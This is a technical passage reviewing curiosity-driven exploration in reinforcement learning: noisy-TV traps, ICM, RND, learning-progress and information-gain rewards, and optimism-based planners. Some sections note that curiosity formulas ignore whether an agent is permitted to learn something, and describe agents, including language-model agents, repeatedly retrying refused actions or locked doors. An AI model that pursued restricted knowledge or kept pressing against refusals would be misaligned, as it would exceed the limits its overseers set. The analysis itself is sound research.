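The same kind of reward can work well in environments with little randomness. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents didn't receive the score or any signal that a game had ended. The researchers withheld the end-of-game signal because it can reveal the aim of a game. In Breakout, for example, an agent rewarded only for each step it stays alive scores well.

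"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared several ways of describing an image to the prediction model. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. The curious agent outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games when its features were learned by predicting its own actions, as in the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), and in 70% when the features came from a fixed random network. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep the ball in play so long that the emulator broke down.

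As in the earlier Mario test, the agents learned to avoid dying because it would have sent them back to familiar scenery. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits such games because their designers lead players through a series of new challenges, so looking for novelty often brings points. But in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play.

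The researchers didn't notice any agent getting stuck on noise in these games, so they built a test for it in a 3-D maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, but agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel.

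The television drastically slowed learning, both with ICM's features and with random ones. The study shows the delay in learning curves but gives no single figure for it. With enough training, some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently, probably because they also received a task reward, which an agent rewarded only for curiosity would lack. An agent that still takes some random actions may stumble on the goal, and the task reward there can then outweigh the curiosity reward from the television.

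Mavor-Parker and colleagues later found a natural trap of this kind in an Atari game, by watching published videos of an ICM agent playing Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks move to random places. The agent drove in and out repeatedly, dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. Its score went up because a bank would sometimes appear on top of the car. But the researchers found that the amount of the maze the car covered dropped sharply when the score began to rise. Game scores, the main measure in the 54-environment study, can therefore rise even when an agent is trapped.

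### Why a remote control defeats ICM

Static that covers part of the agent's view wherever it goes adds roughly the same amount to the reward at every step. This can make the reward harder to learn from, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another. A television playing in one room is worse for an agent that predicts pixels, because the extra error, and therefore the extra reward, occurs only in that room. ICM's features can leave out the television's picture, because it doesn't help identify which action the agent took.

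A remote control changes this. If a button switches the television to a random channel, a change of picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the picture helps ICM's inverse model guess actions. The encoder processes each image separately, so a change can show up in the features only if they contain something about what was on the screen before and after. Training the inverse model, which was supposed to filter out noise, therefore puts noise into the features. The forward model must then predict those features for a random channel, and its error never falls below their variance.

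In some cases the features wouldn't need to contain so much. If the button always produced static, one feature meaning "static" would be enough to identify the action, and the forward model could predict it. Experiments suggest that learned features are rarely that simple. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* used a standard task in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, and added a control that, when the agent switched it on, froze the car and replaced the agent's readings of position and speed with random numbers. An agent with ICM-style features covered 91% of the possible combinations of position and speed without this control, but only 13% with it. Freezing the car would slow down any explorer, so noise doesn't account for the whole drop, but under the same conditions random network distillation (RND) fell only from 46% to 28%.

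### When counts and RND tire of the screen

Count-based bonuses and RND depend on how familiar an observation is, so they fade if observations repeat. If a television shows ten fixed pictures in random order, then after 1,000 views the agent has seen each picture about 100 times, and a bonus of β/√N has fallen to a tenth of its starting value. RND's reward will be close to zero. An agent rewarded for its error in predicting the next picture would keep watching, because it still can't predict which picture comes next.

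Now suppose the screen has 200 pixels that each turn black or white at random. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible pictures, so in practice none appears twice. A tally of exact pictures therefore gives the full bonus every time. RND's predictor could in principle learn to match the target on all of them, but Jarrett and colleagues warn that it may never do so if the noise is varied enough.

RND does get stuck in practice. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added a button to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with photographs from a standard image collection. The button trapped agents using RND, ICM and pixel prediction. They conclude that RND remains vulnerable when the trap shows many new images.

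*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a milder trap, in a grid where a noisy television in one room brought the number of distinct states to 371. An RND agent visited 91% of them and spent roughly two to four times as long in the television room as an agent trained simply to reach a given goal. Because there were so few states, their novelty ran out, and the television reduced the RND agent's success at its task by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

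The input to a curiosity reward matters as much as the method used to compute it. In the half-random grid from *Curiosity-Critic*, an RND agent that received the pictures spent only 1.3% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half. An RND agent that received its position instead spent 52.8% there, because the grid had only 900 squares and all of them soon became familiar. An agent that counted visits to squares spent 58.7% there.

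Both of these agents escaped the noise, but they split their time almost evenly between learnable and noisy squares. The counting agent's model of the learnable half was poor, with an average error of about 5.6, compared with 2.3 for random movement. The paper attributes this to the visits wasted on noisy squares. That can't be the full explanation, because the RND agent that received positions spent even less of its late training in the learnable half, yet reached an error of 2.2.

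### An alarm that the agent never checks

These agents all learned by trial and error, but researchers had already seen the same weakness in purely theoretical agents, so imperfect training does not fully explain it. In 2011 the computer scientist Laurent Orseau and a co-author described an ideal agent, designed for worlds without randomness, whose only goal was to gain knowledge. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the non-profit AI research institute MIRI, Orseau said that this agent might mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He and two colleagues were then finishing a version for random environments that would not have this defect.

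The 2026 paper *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, by Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, proves a more detailed result of this kind. It determines which policies maximize expected reward, without modeling training.

The agent faces a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. It starts out believing that there is a 1/2 chance the alarm will never ring, a 1/4 chance that it will ring at the first opportunity, a 1/8 chance that it will ring at the second, and so on. At the start it makes one choice that it can't reverse:

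- If it inspects the machine, it finds out whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays blank.
- If it plays, it doesn't find out, but the display stays on. From then on the display shows a digit, which the agent chooses by pressing one of two buttons, and a colour, which is a coin flip.

In both cases the agent will notice the alarm if it rings. It also knows from the start how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from the display.

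Inspection is the better way to explore. An agent that has inspected can reproduce everything a playing agent would have seen by copying its own record of the alarm and flipping a coin for each colour. However long the alarm has been silent, a playing agent can't work out the answer that inspection would have given, because the alarm might still ring later. In the worst case, it can do no better than guess.

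The count-based bonus nevertheless favours playing. The machine has only four possible observations, numbered 0 to 3, and after an inspection it nearly always shows 0, so the count for 0 climbs quickly and the bonus shrinks. Playing produces a more even mix, so no single count rises as fast. Under the paper's formulas, an inspecting agent gets a total bonus of at most 16.6 over 64 steps, while an agent that keeps pressing the second button gets at least 19.5. For every horizon of 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips the inspection. The number 64 was chosen to simplify the proof, and the true threshold may be lower. Without a horizon or discounting, all policies tie because each has an infinite total bonus.

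Rewards for surprise also favour playing whenever the discount factor is between 0 and 1. On the first step, either choice leads to four equally likely observations, so the expected surprise is two bits for each, even though only the inspection reveals anything. On every later step, the colour on the display adds one more bit, while a blank display adds none.

The alarm is also more surprising to an agent that hasn't inspected. At the first opportunity for it to ring, the expected surprise is 0.81 bits without the inspection and 0.5 bits with it, so the agent earns more by remaining ignorant. Playing is no worse at any step, so making the agent more patient, with a discount factor closer to 1, doesn't change its choice. The paper proves the same for a second reward, whose expected value is the expected squared error of the agent's probability forecast minus 1.

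These policies are optimal for their rewards, so the fault is in the rewards and better training can't correct it. A more capable learner would only skip the inspection more reliably. The example is extreme, though, because the choice is permanent and the agent already has a perfect model of the display. The count result applies to a simple tally of four observations, not to the image models that researchers use in Atari games, and the proofs don't cover RND or learning progress.

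Empowerment, another well-known curiosity reward, fails for a different reason. It measures how much influence an agent's actions have on what it will observe. While the display is on, the buttons control the digit, which gives the agent one bit of empowerment. Inspection turns the display off, so the agent loses that influence. Every optimal policy therefore skips inspection, whether the agent maximises long-run average reward or discounted total reward.

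An agent rewarded for information gain earns nothing from the colours, because they don't change its beliefs about the alarm. Every optimal policy therefore correctly inspects, for any finite horizon and any discount factor below 1. But if the agent sums its gains over an unlimited future without discounting, every policy earns exactly two bits. An agent that only waits also loses its uncertainty eventually, on average, and the total doesn't depend on when it learns.

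Other measures of belief change can favor learning less, even without noise. In a separate example, an agent is trying to learn four unknown bits. One action reveals all four at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time. If the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the first action gives a reward of 1.875 and the second gives up to 3, because each separate revelation changes the probabilities again. With a discount factor of 0.9 or more, the optimal agent chooses the second action. If the reward is information gain, the first action gives four bits and the second gives at most three.

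## Which curiosity rewards ignore noise, and what do they seek instead?

Part of an agent's error in predicting a flickering pixel is noise that training can't remove, and the rest comes from a poor model and shrinks with training. A reward that ignores noise should depend only on the part that shrinks, but the agent observes only the sum of the two, so it needs some way to estimate how much of its error will remain.

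Researchers have tried to keep curiosity rewards from favoring noise by predicting the noise and subtracting it, comparing the predictions of several models, accounting for chance after the outcome is known, and measuring how fast the error falls. Information gain avoids the problem by rewarding changes in belief instead of prediction errors.

### Subtracting predicted noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, gave the prediction network a second output. Besides a guess at each pixel of the next observation, it produces a variance, which estimates how far that guess will typically miss. The curiosity reward is then

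squared error − w × predicted variance

summed over the pixels, where w is a weight that the designers choose.

Nobody labels the noisy pixels for the network. It learns which they are from its training loss, which for a pixel with value x, prediction m and predicted variance v is

(x − m)² / v + λ ln v

A larger v reduces the first term and increases the second. The two balance when v equals the average squared error divided by λ (lambda). With λ = 1, the flickering pixel gets m = 0.5 and v = 0.25, and with w = 1 its reward averages zero. For Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the researchers set w = 2, which makes that average −0.25, so the agent loses reward by watching.

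They also tested the method in a grid of connected rooms, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. The noise made an ordinary prediction-error agent visit far fewer places but hardly affected the agent with noise subtraction. The results depended heavily on the settings, though. In tests with an early version of the code, an agent with λ = 0.1 found 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it, while an agent with λ = 1 found 85 without the noise and 5 with it. Observations in this game are mostly empty, and the network predicted too little variance unless λ was small.

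In the two video games, noise subtraction clearly outperformed every other method when the agent had a button that showed random photographs, but the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) and random network distillation (RND) did better without the button. Combining noise subtraction with ICM's features also freed the agent from the trap in Bank Heist. An agent using a version that predicted pixels learned that the police don't chase a car that robs no banks, so it could drive around the maze for very long stretches. This agent explored well in four of its five runs and stopped exploring in the fifth.

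The subtraction can also remove error that more practice would eliminate, because the variance output fits the network's current average error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues add that the variance estimates may become less reliable as the agent goes further into new territory, where it most needs them.

### Comparing several models

In 2019 Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed training several prediction models on the same experience and rewarding the agent for the variance of their predictions. If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a pixel in a new corridor, the variance is 0.06. As the models train on the corridor, their predictions converge on the right value and the reward goes to zero. It also goes to zero at the flickering pixel, because every model ends up predicting about 0.5. The formula doesn't include the actual outcome, so an agent can compute the reward for an action before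 taking it.

The method requires several networks instead of one, which takes a lot of compute when the networks are large. Jarrett and colleagues also warn that the networks often converge on the same outputs while there is still something to learn, and the reward then disappears.

Noise can also trap agents rewarded for disagreement between their models. The random values in the grid of rooms didn't trap them, but the photographs in Mario and Space Invaders did, and in Mario, static with random pixel values affected them even more. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the method fails when the trap contains many new states. This is probably because an agent that keeps pressing the button has to predict each time from a picture that none of its models has seen, and models tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

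### Accounting for chance in hindsight

Someone bets that a die will show a six and loses. A player who knows the rules couldn't have predicted this for certain, but can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five, which made the loss inevitable. This player learned nothing from the bet, even though its outcome was unpredictable. A player who doesn't know the rules couldn't explain the loss even after seeing the die.

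Jarrett and colleagues turned this example into a reward. One network, the generator, produces a list of numbers from a completed step, which should describe whatever was due to chance. A second network, the reconstructor, is meant to reproduce the outcome from the starting situation, the action and these numbers. The agent's reward comes mainly from the reconstructor's error.

An ICM agent earns a reward forever at a door that leads to one of two corridors at random. With the new method, the generator can record which corridor the door led to and the reconstructor reproduces it, so the error is zero.

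The generator could also copy the whole outcome into its list, which would make the error zero everywhere and end all exploration. To prevent this, the method adds a penalty whenever the list contains information about the starting situation or the action. A third network estimates the penalty by learning to distinguish a step's own list from those of other steps. A new corridor's appearance depends on where the agent is, so the list can't include it without a penalty. The agent therefore keeps earning a reward there until the reconstructor has learned what the corridor looks like.

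Jarrett and colleagues prove that, if the error has enough weight relative to the penalty, the reward is never smaller than the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real probabilities of the outcomes and the model's. If the networks can represent the truth, the reward reaches zero once they have learned it. A plain prediction-error reward is also never smaller than this divergence, but in a random environment it is always larger.

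They added the hindsight method to BYOL-Explore, a strong prediction-error agent, and tested both versions in a maze with four checkpoints. When one action covered the view with random pixels, the original chose that action endlessly, while the hindsight version explored as well as it did without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, they made the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of the new one. With curiosity as the only reward, the original stopped making progress almost at once, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. The two did equally well in the game without this randomness. Each result comes from only three runs.

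### Rewarding improvement

The simplest version of learning progress, Schmidhuber's remedy from 1991, compares the error on an observation just before and just after the model trains on it. This still gives a small reward for noise, because training on an outcome usually moves the prediction towards that outcome, whether or not there was anything to learn. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for the flickering pixel, the pixel turns white (1), and training moves the prediction to 0.52. The error on that observation falls from 0.25 to 0.2304, so the agent receives a reward of 0.0196. But the model hasn't improved, since its expected error on the next flicker has risen slightly, from 0.25 to 0.2504.

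*Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduces a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM) that uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. After each step, the program takes the natural logarithm of the model's mean squared error and stores it in a short queue, along with the observation and the action. (In a maze test the queue held 100 entries.)

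At regular intervals the dynamics model trains on its accumulated experience. The second network, the error model, trains at the same time on the queue. Those entries date from before the dynamics model's update, so the error model learns how wrong the previous version typically was after a given observation and action. The reward is

expected log error of the old model − actual log error of the new model

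In a corridor where the typical error has fallen from 0.16 to 0.04, the reward is ln 0.16 − ln 0.04 = 1.39. At the flickering pixel, once the model has settled on 0.5, the old and new errors are both 0.25 and the reward is zero. Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the proportion by which the error falls. A fall from 0.0016 to 0.0004 also gives 1.39, so an agent has no reason to prefer places with strong contrast. The reward can be negative if the new model's error is larger than the error model predicted, which could happen on a first visit to a difficult place.

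The paper also proves a link between this kind of reward and information gain. The proof assumes that the log-probability of the data, under any particular setting of the model's parameters, is −c times the log of the mean squared error plus a constant, where c is a positive number. The reward r is the average log error over all the settings that seemed plausible before the data arrived, minus the log error of the best-fitting setting afterwards. Then

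r ≥ information gain / c

The proof combines two inequalities. The average log-probability of the data under the old beliefs can't exceed the logarithm of the average probability, and the best-fitting setting fits the data at least as well as the new beliefs do on average. Together, they imply that r is at least as large as the right-hand side. If different settings produce different errors, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

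*Beyond Noisy-TVs* calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem proves something weaker. A high reward can come with a small gain, and the agent doesn't necessarily learn more from an observation that earns a higher reward. The algorithm also differs from the theorem because its error model averages over one network's recent errors instead of over every plausible setting of the parameters.

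### How well learning progress works

In a simple test with handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same 0 and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both reached zero after about 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps and gave a higher reward for the random digits until then.

The maze test used three connected rooms with 2,176 possible states and no task reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM visited more states than any other method in both, averaging 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations in the same attempt did best, with 1,276. LPM visited about 1,269 states there, judging from its average of 1,347.6 across the three versions, which is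 slightly fewer than it visited in either noisy maze.

The difference was larger in the task with the car in a valley. The figures below are the share of positions and speeds each agent covered, with and without the control that produced random readings.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
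| Distance from earlier observations | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Distance between successive states | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| ICM-style features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

LPM lost the least coverage with noise, but four of the six other methods covered more than LPM without it. LPM's lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain. Each method was run only five times, and LPM's results had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the two averages.

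In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM's reward gradually fell as the agent ran out of new places, then jumped when the agent entered an unfamiliar region after about 20 million steps. So the reward still responded to new places, at least where the dynamics model could improve.

The idea for LPM came from research on people. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* cites a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people track their own learning progress as they explore. But people can still be drawn to noise. Modirshanechi and colleagues found that novelty also attracts people in random environments, which is closer to how a count-based bonus works.

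### Estimating the error that will remain

*Curiosity-Critic* instead aims to reduce the model's error on everything the agent has seen so far. Checking every past observation after each training step would take too long, but the improvements on each observation add up to its first error minus its last. If the error is 0.9 when the agent first sees an observation, and training later reduces it to 0.6, 0.4 and finally 0.1, the improvements of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 total 0.8, which is 0.9 minus 0.1. Without discounting, a visit is therefore worth the error at the time minus the error that will remain when training ends.

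The agent can't know that final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic trains on the model's error just after each update. Its estimates start out rough and improve as the model does. The reward is

current error − critic's estimate of the error that will remain

The paper shows that older rewards are special cases of this formula. Setting the remaining error to zero gives the ordinary prediction-error reward, and replacing it with the error after a single update gives one-step learning progress.

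The critic's task is easier than the model's, because it only needs to learn how hard each observation is to predict. The test was the paper's half-random grid. After 400 of the 35,000 steps, the critic's average estimate for the random squares was within 5% of the true value. Results for the learnable half, averaged over five runs, were:

| Reward | Time spent there late in training | Model's final error there |
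|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | about 0% | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| Error minus critic's estimate, critic is a lookup table | 32.0% | 1.91 |
| Error minus critic's estimate, critic is a network | 70.9% | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 95.3% | 1.74 |

Like the prediction-error agent, the agent rewarded for one-step learning progress ended with a worse model than random movement produced, probably because it still received small rewards for noise. The agent with a network as its critic did better than all the others except one that knew the true noise level, which no real explorer would know. The network could apply what it learned about one square to others in the same row or column, whereas the lookup table learned about each square separately. All these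 results come from one small grid without walls, and it is still unknown how the method behaves with complex images.

The error that remains after training also depends on the learner. If a network is too small to learn a pattern, the pattern counts as noise, and the agent stops seeking it out. The paper presents this as an efficient use of limited capacity. It also means that a more capable model would get rewards from more of the world, since it could reduce more of its errors.

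### The ideal knowledge-seeker

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an ideal curious agent whose only goal is to gather as much information as possible about the unknown world. The agent keeps a complete list of hypotheses about how the world works, each weighted by how likely it is to be true. Orseau was finishing this version, which is for random environments, when he warned of an agent staring at a detuned television.

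The earlier agent sought observations that it considered improbable. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter explain why this fails in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The agent can find an observation improbable either because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true or because the outcome is random even under the true hypothesis. In a world without randomness, only the first reason applies, so the agent seeks things it can learn. In any other world, noise distracts it, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes.

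The newer agent is rewarded for reducing the entropy of the weights it gives its hypotheses, which measures how undecided it is between them. Pure noise leaves the weights unchanged, so it earns no reward. The agent does not need a separate estimate of the noise, because each hypothesis already includes the randomness it predicts.

A single observation can also leave the agent less certain. Suppose it is 90% sure that a maze's exit is in the east wing, and a signpost that is right nine times in ten points west. Its beliefs move to 50% for each wing, and its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Measured as a fall in entropy, the reward is −0.53 bits. Measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old, it is +0.74 bits. Averaged over both directions in which the signpost might point, however, the two measures give the same expected reward of 0.21 bits, so an agent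 that plans by expected reward makes the same choices with either. (This quantity also goes by the name Bayesian surprise, and some AI research agents use it to choose what to investigate.)

Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids actions leading to traps it can't escape, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. It can predict those consequences because its hypotheses describe the whole environment, so evidence from one place can show what would happen in another. The proofs apply to an agent that can list every possible hypothesis, including the true one. In the most general case, the list contains every environment that a computer program could generate, which is too many for any real machine to work through.

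Aslanides and colleagues built small approximations and tested them in 10-by-10 mazes. One square held a dispenser that gave 100 points at random, three times in four. In one experiment, the agents knew the layout and only had to find the dispenser. After they found it, its rewards were the only randomness left, and the agents that sought improbable observations stayed beside it. The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn and wandered at random.

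In another experiment the agents didn't know the layout either. The information-seeking agent came across the dispenser early, ignored it and went on exploring. By step 440 it had seen more than 90% of the maze, and it was still gaining information from familiar squares as it refined its estimates. How much it explored depended on how much its hypotheses left uncertain.

Tracking beliefs exactly is impractical for an agent that learns from images, and even approximating them takes a lot of computation. The simpler methods are appealing largely because they come close to the same result with only one or two extra networks.

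### Where an agent goes once noise stops paying

Removing the reward for noise also changes how far an agent will travel to learn something. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the flickering screen forever is worth 25 to a prediction-error agent, while staying in a new corridor is worth only about 4.7, so the agent never goes far from the screen.

If the reward includes only reducible error, the screen is worth nothing and the corridor is still worth 4.7. From 100 steps away, the corridor is worth about 1.7, and the agent heads for it because the screen no longer gives it a reason to stay.

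The half-random grid shows the same shift, since subtracting the true noise level raised the share of late time the agent spent in the learnable half from almost nothing to 95.3%. Better protection against noise therefore makes an agent more selective about what it studies, but it selects what it can learn, and none of these formulas accounts for whether it is allowed to learn it. A restricted scientific field has real patterns that the agent hasn't learned, so it resembles the corridor more than the screen.

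## Why can a place the agent avoids stay attractive?

A new corridor becomes familiar because the agent walks through it. If the agent stays out of a place, that place keeps its novelty while everywhere else becomes less interesting.

Suppose a building has nine open rooms and one closed room that the agent has never entered. The count-based bonus for entering a room is 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier visits.

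| | After 100 visits to each open room | After 10,000 visits to each |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for another visit to an open room | 0.0995 | 0.0100 |
| Bonus for one tour of all nine open rooms | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Bonus for a first visit to the closed room | 1 | 1 |
| Closed room compared with one open room | 10 times | 100 times |

The bonus for the closed room stays at 1 while the bonuses for the alternatives shrink. The ratio between them is √(n + 1), which has no upper limit.

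With random network distillation (RND), the closed room's reward can even rise in absolute terms. RND normalises prediction error by dividing it by the variation in the agent's curiosity returns. If those returns shrink as the open rooms become familiar, the same prediction error produces a larger reward.

### Agents that learn only from rewards they have received

The bonus of 1 affects the agent's behaviour only if the program takes it into account before the first visit. Many programs don't, because they learn the value of an action only from rewards the agent has already received after taking it. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) calls this reactive exploration: the agent comes across something new by accident, receives a bonus and goes back for more. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a bonus used this way can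 encourage a return visit but not a first one.

*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example. An agent has two actions, one worth 0.1 and one worth 1, and its estimate for each starts at zero. Suppose its first, random choice is the worse action. The estimate for that action rises towards 0.1 while the other stays at zero, so an agent that always chooses the action with the higher estimate repeats the worse one forever. A curiosity bonus widens the gap, because it raises the estimate for the action the agent has already tried.

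In practice such agents do enter new places, partly through random actions and partly because neural networks generalise. If earlier doors led to rewards, the network may assign a high value to a door that looks like them. But this generalisation is unreliable. Rashid and colleagues trained ten networks that started with high outputs everywhere on a few data points, and found that they generalised in very different ways to inputs between and beyond those points. Networks that estimate the bonus itself have a similar weakness. According to *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a network that learns a count-based bonus tends to output almost zero for a state unlike anything in its training, although the bonus should be largest there. The paper's remedy is to add the output of a fixed random network, so that a new state starts with a count of about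 one.

Without a correction of this kind, an agent could keep walking past the closed room and never learn that entering it brings a reward. The Mario agent that couldn't jump the pit was in much the same position.

### Agents that value a place in advance

To fix this problem, Rashid and colleagues add C/(N + 1)ᴹ to the estimate for each action, where N is the number of times the agent has tried it and the designers choose C and M. With C = 1 and M = 2, the worse action in their example has a total of 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 after one try. The untried action has 0 + 1 = 1, so the agent tries it next. The agent also uses these raised estimates to calculate the value of the places that lead to a choice. A corridor with an untried door therefore keeps a high value, and so does the route to that corridor. On tasks where rewards are rare, the method clearly outperformed a similar agent that had only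 a bonus added to its rewards.

This approach, called optimism under uncertainty, treats whatever the agent hasn't tried as very good until experience shows otherwise. UCRL, a planning algorithm, applies the idea to a whole environment. It keeps a range of plausible values for every reward and transition probability, then plans for the most favourable environment within those ranges. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) explains that UCRL assigns the maximum possible reward to any state it has never visited and assumes that every route there is as likely to work as the data allow.

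For agents that see images, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, used disagreement among models to value places in advance. Their agent, Plan2Explore, repeats four steps:

1. It trains a world model on its experience so far. The model compresses images into short internal states and predicts how each action changes them.
2. It trains five small networks on the same experience. Each one predicts the features of the next image from the current state and action.
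3. It imagines long sequences of actions inside the world model. The reward for each imagined step is the variance of the five predictions, and the policy trains on these imagined rewards alone.
4. It runs the policy in the real environment and adds the results to its experience.

If the agent imagines stepping through the closed door and the five networks predict different outcomes, it expects a reward there, even though it has never opened the door. As long as it stays out, the networks don't get the data that would make their predictions converge.

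Sekar and colleagues compared this agent with a version that could plan only one step beyond its recorded experience. The agent that could plan further did better on simulated movement tasks such as walking and running, which supports the idea that planning ahead to reach something new is more efficient than returning to it after finding it.

Recent papers still use planners of this kind. *SOMBRL* (2025) adds the model's uncertainty to the task reward and shows that this amounts to acting on an optimistic estimate. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) samples several possible futures from a single model and favours actions for which the samples differ, while also steering towards a goal.

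But even a planner may ignore the closed room. The five networks might happen to make similar predictions about what is inside, and a world model trained only on data in which the door is shut might never predict an open door.

### Knocking on a locked door

Now let the agent try the door and find it locked. The door stays shut and looks the same as before, which is easy to predict. After a few attempts, the prediction-error reward for knocking is close to zero. A bonus that counts knocks shrinks too, and so does RND's reward for the sight of the shut door. An agent that learns only from rewards it has received will lose interest. (If the lock answered every knock with a different random message, the door would turn into a noisy television.)

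Some agents take longer to stop trying refused actions. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trained language-model agents in games that accept only certain actions at each point. After the first refused action in an episode, an agent trained without a curiosity term attempted about ten more. An agent with a small penalty for seeing the same observation again attempted about five more, because repeated failures gave it no new observations.

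A planner, by contrast, lowers only its estimated chance of getting in when it is refused entry to a room. The refusal reveals nothing about what is inside, so the planner's uncertainty about the room stays as high as before.

How fast that chance falls depends on what the planner believes about locks. If it believes the lock never changes, one refusal lowers the chance to zero. Suppose instead it believes that each knock has a fixed but unknown chance of working, and at first considers every value equally likely. Its estimate after k refusals is 1/(k + 2). If getting in is worth 1, the expected value of the next knock is 0.5 at the start, 0.1 after 8 refusals and 0.01 after 98.

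The planner compares these values with the bonus in the open rooms, which is also falling, so the locked room can become the better option again after the planner has given up on it. When each open room has had 100 visits and gives a bonus of 0.0995, the planner gives up after its ninth knock. By the time each has had 10,000 visits, it will have come back and knocked 99 times in total. These figures ignore discounting, travel time and the value of learning about the lock.

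Fruit and colleagues found a similar pattern in a standard taxi simulation. The simulation lists 500 states, one for each combination of taxi position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of them can never occur. UCRL assigned the maximum reward to those 100 states and kept trying to reach them. Its total loss compared with the best policy grew in proportion to time, so it was not learning to stop.

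The TUCRL algorithm assumes that an action can't lead to an unvisited state once the agent has tried the action often enough without getting there. The number of tries required increases with time, so the agent periodically tries again. In a test with three states, one of them unreachable, these attempts caused sudden jumps in the agent's losses, at longer and longer intervals. The total number of steps spent on such attempts grows roughly with the square root of time, much as the number of knocks grows with the square root of the visits to each open room.

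An agent that starts without relevant knowledge cannot avoid some retrying. Fruit and colleagues consider an agent that can earn 1/2 per step by staying where it is, or take an action that moves it, with unknown probability ε, to a place where it can earn 1 per step. They prove that no algorithm can both learn reasonably quickly for every ε above zero and keep its losses growing only logarithmically when ε is exactly zero. An agent that gives up early will miss some better places that its action reaches only rarely. Information supplied in advance helps. For example, the algorithm SCAL, which is given a limit on how much better one state can be than another, appeared to keep its losses growing only logarithmically in the three-state test.

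### Dancing with skulls

Even an agent that doesn't plan can learn to go back to places it visits rarely, because it has already received rewards there.

Burda and colleagues observed that once their RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Its behavior in Pitfall! was similar. The researchers suggest that this "might be related" to dangerous states being hard to reach, and therefore rare in the agent's experience compared with safe ones.

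The bonus formula shows how this could happen. If the agent reaches a hazard once for every 100 visits to a safe room, the hazard's bonus settles at about ten times the safe room's. Unlike the closed room's advantage, which keeps growing, this one stays about the same however long the agent plays.

Burda and colleagues based their explanation on watching the agent and didn't test it separately, but it fits their record of one game, in which many of the spikes in the RND reward came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. The agent's design may also have contributed. Its curiosity return continued past the end of a game, so it lost little curiosity reward by dying. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), which simulated several curiosity rewards in grid worlds, found that fatal danger changes how well each works and that none is best everywhere.

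### A theorem about agents that try everything

Unlike a game, the real world doesn't restart after an agent dies. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly without restarts.

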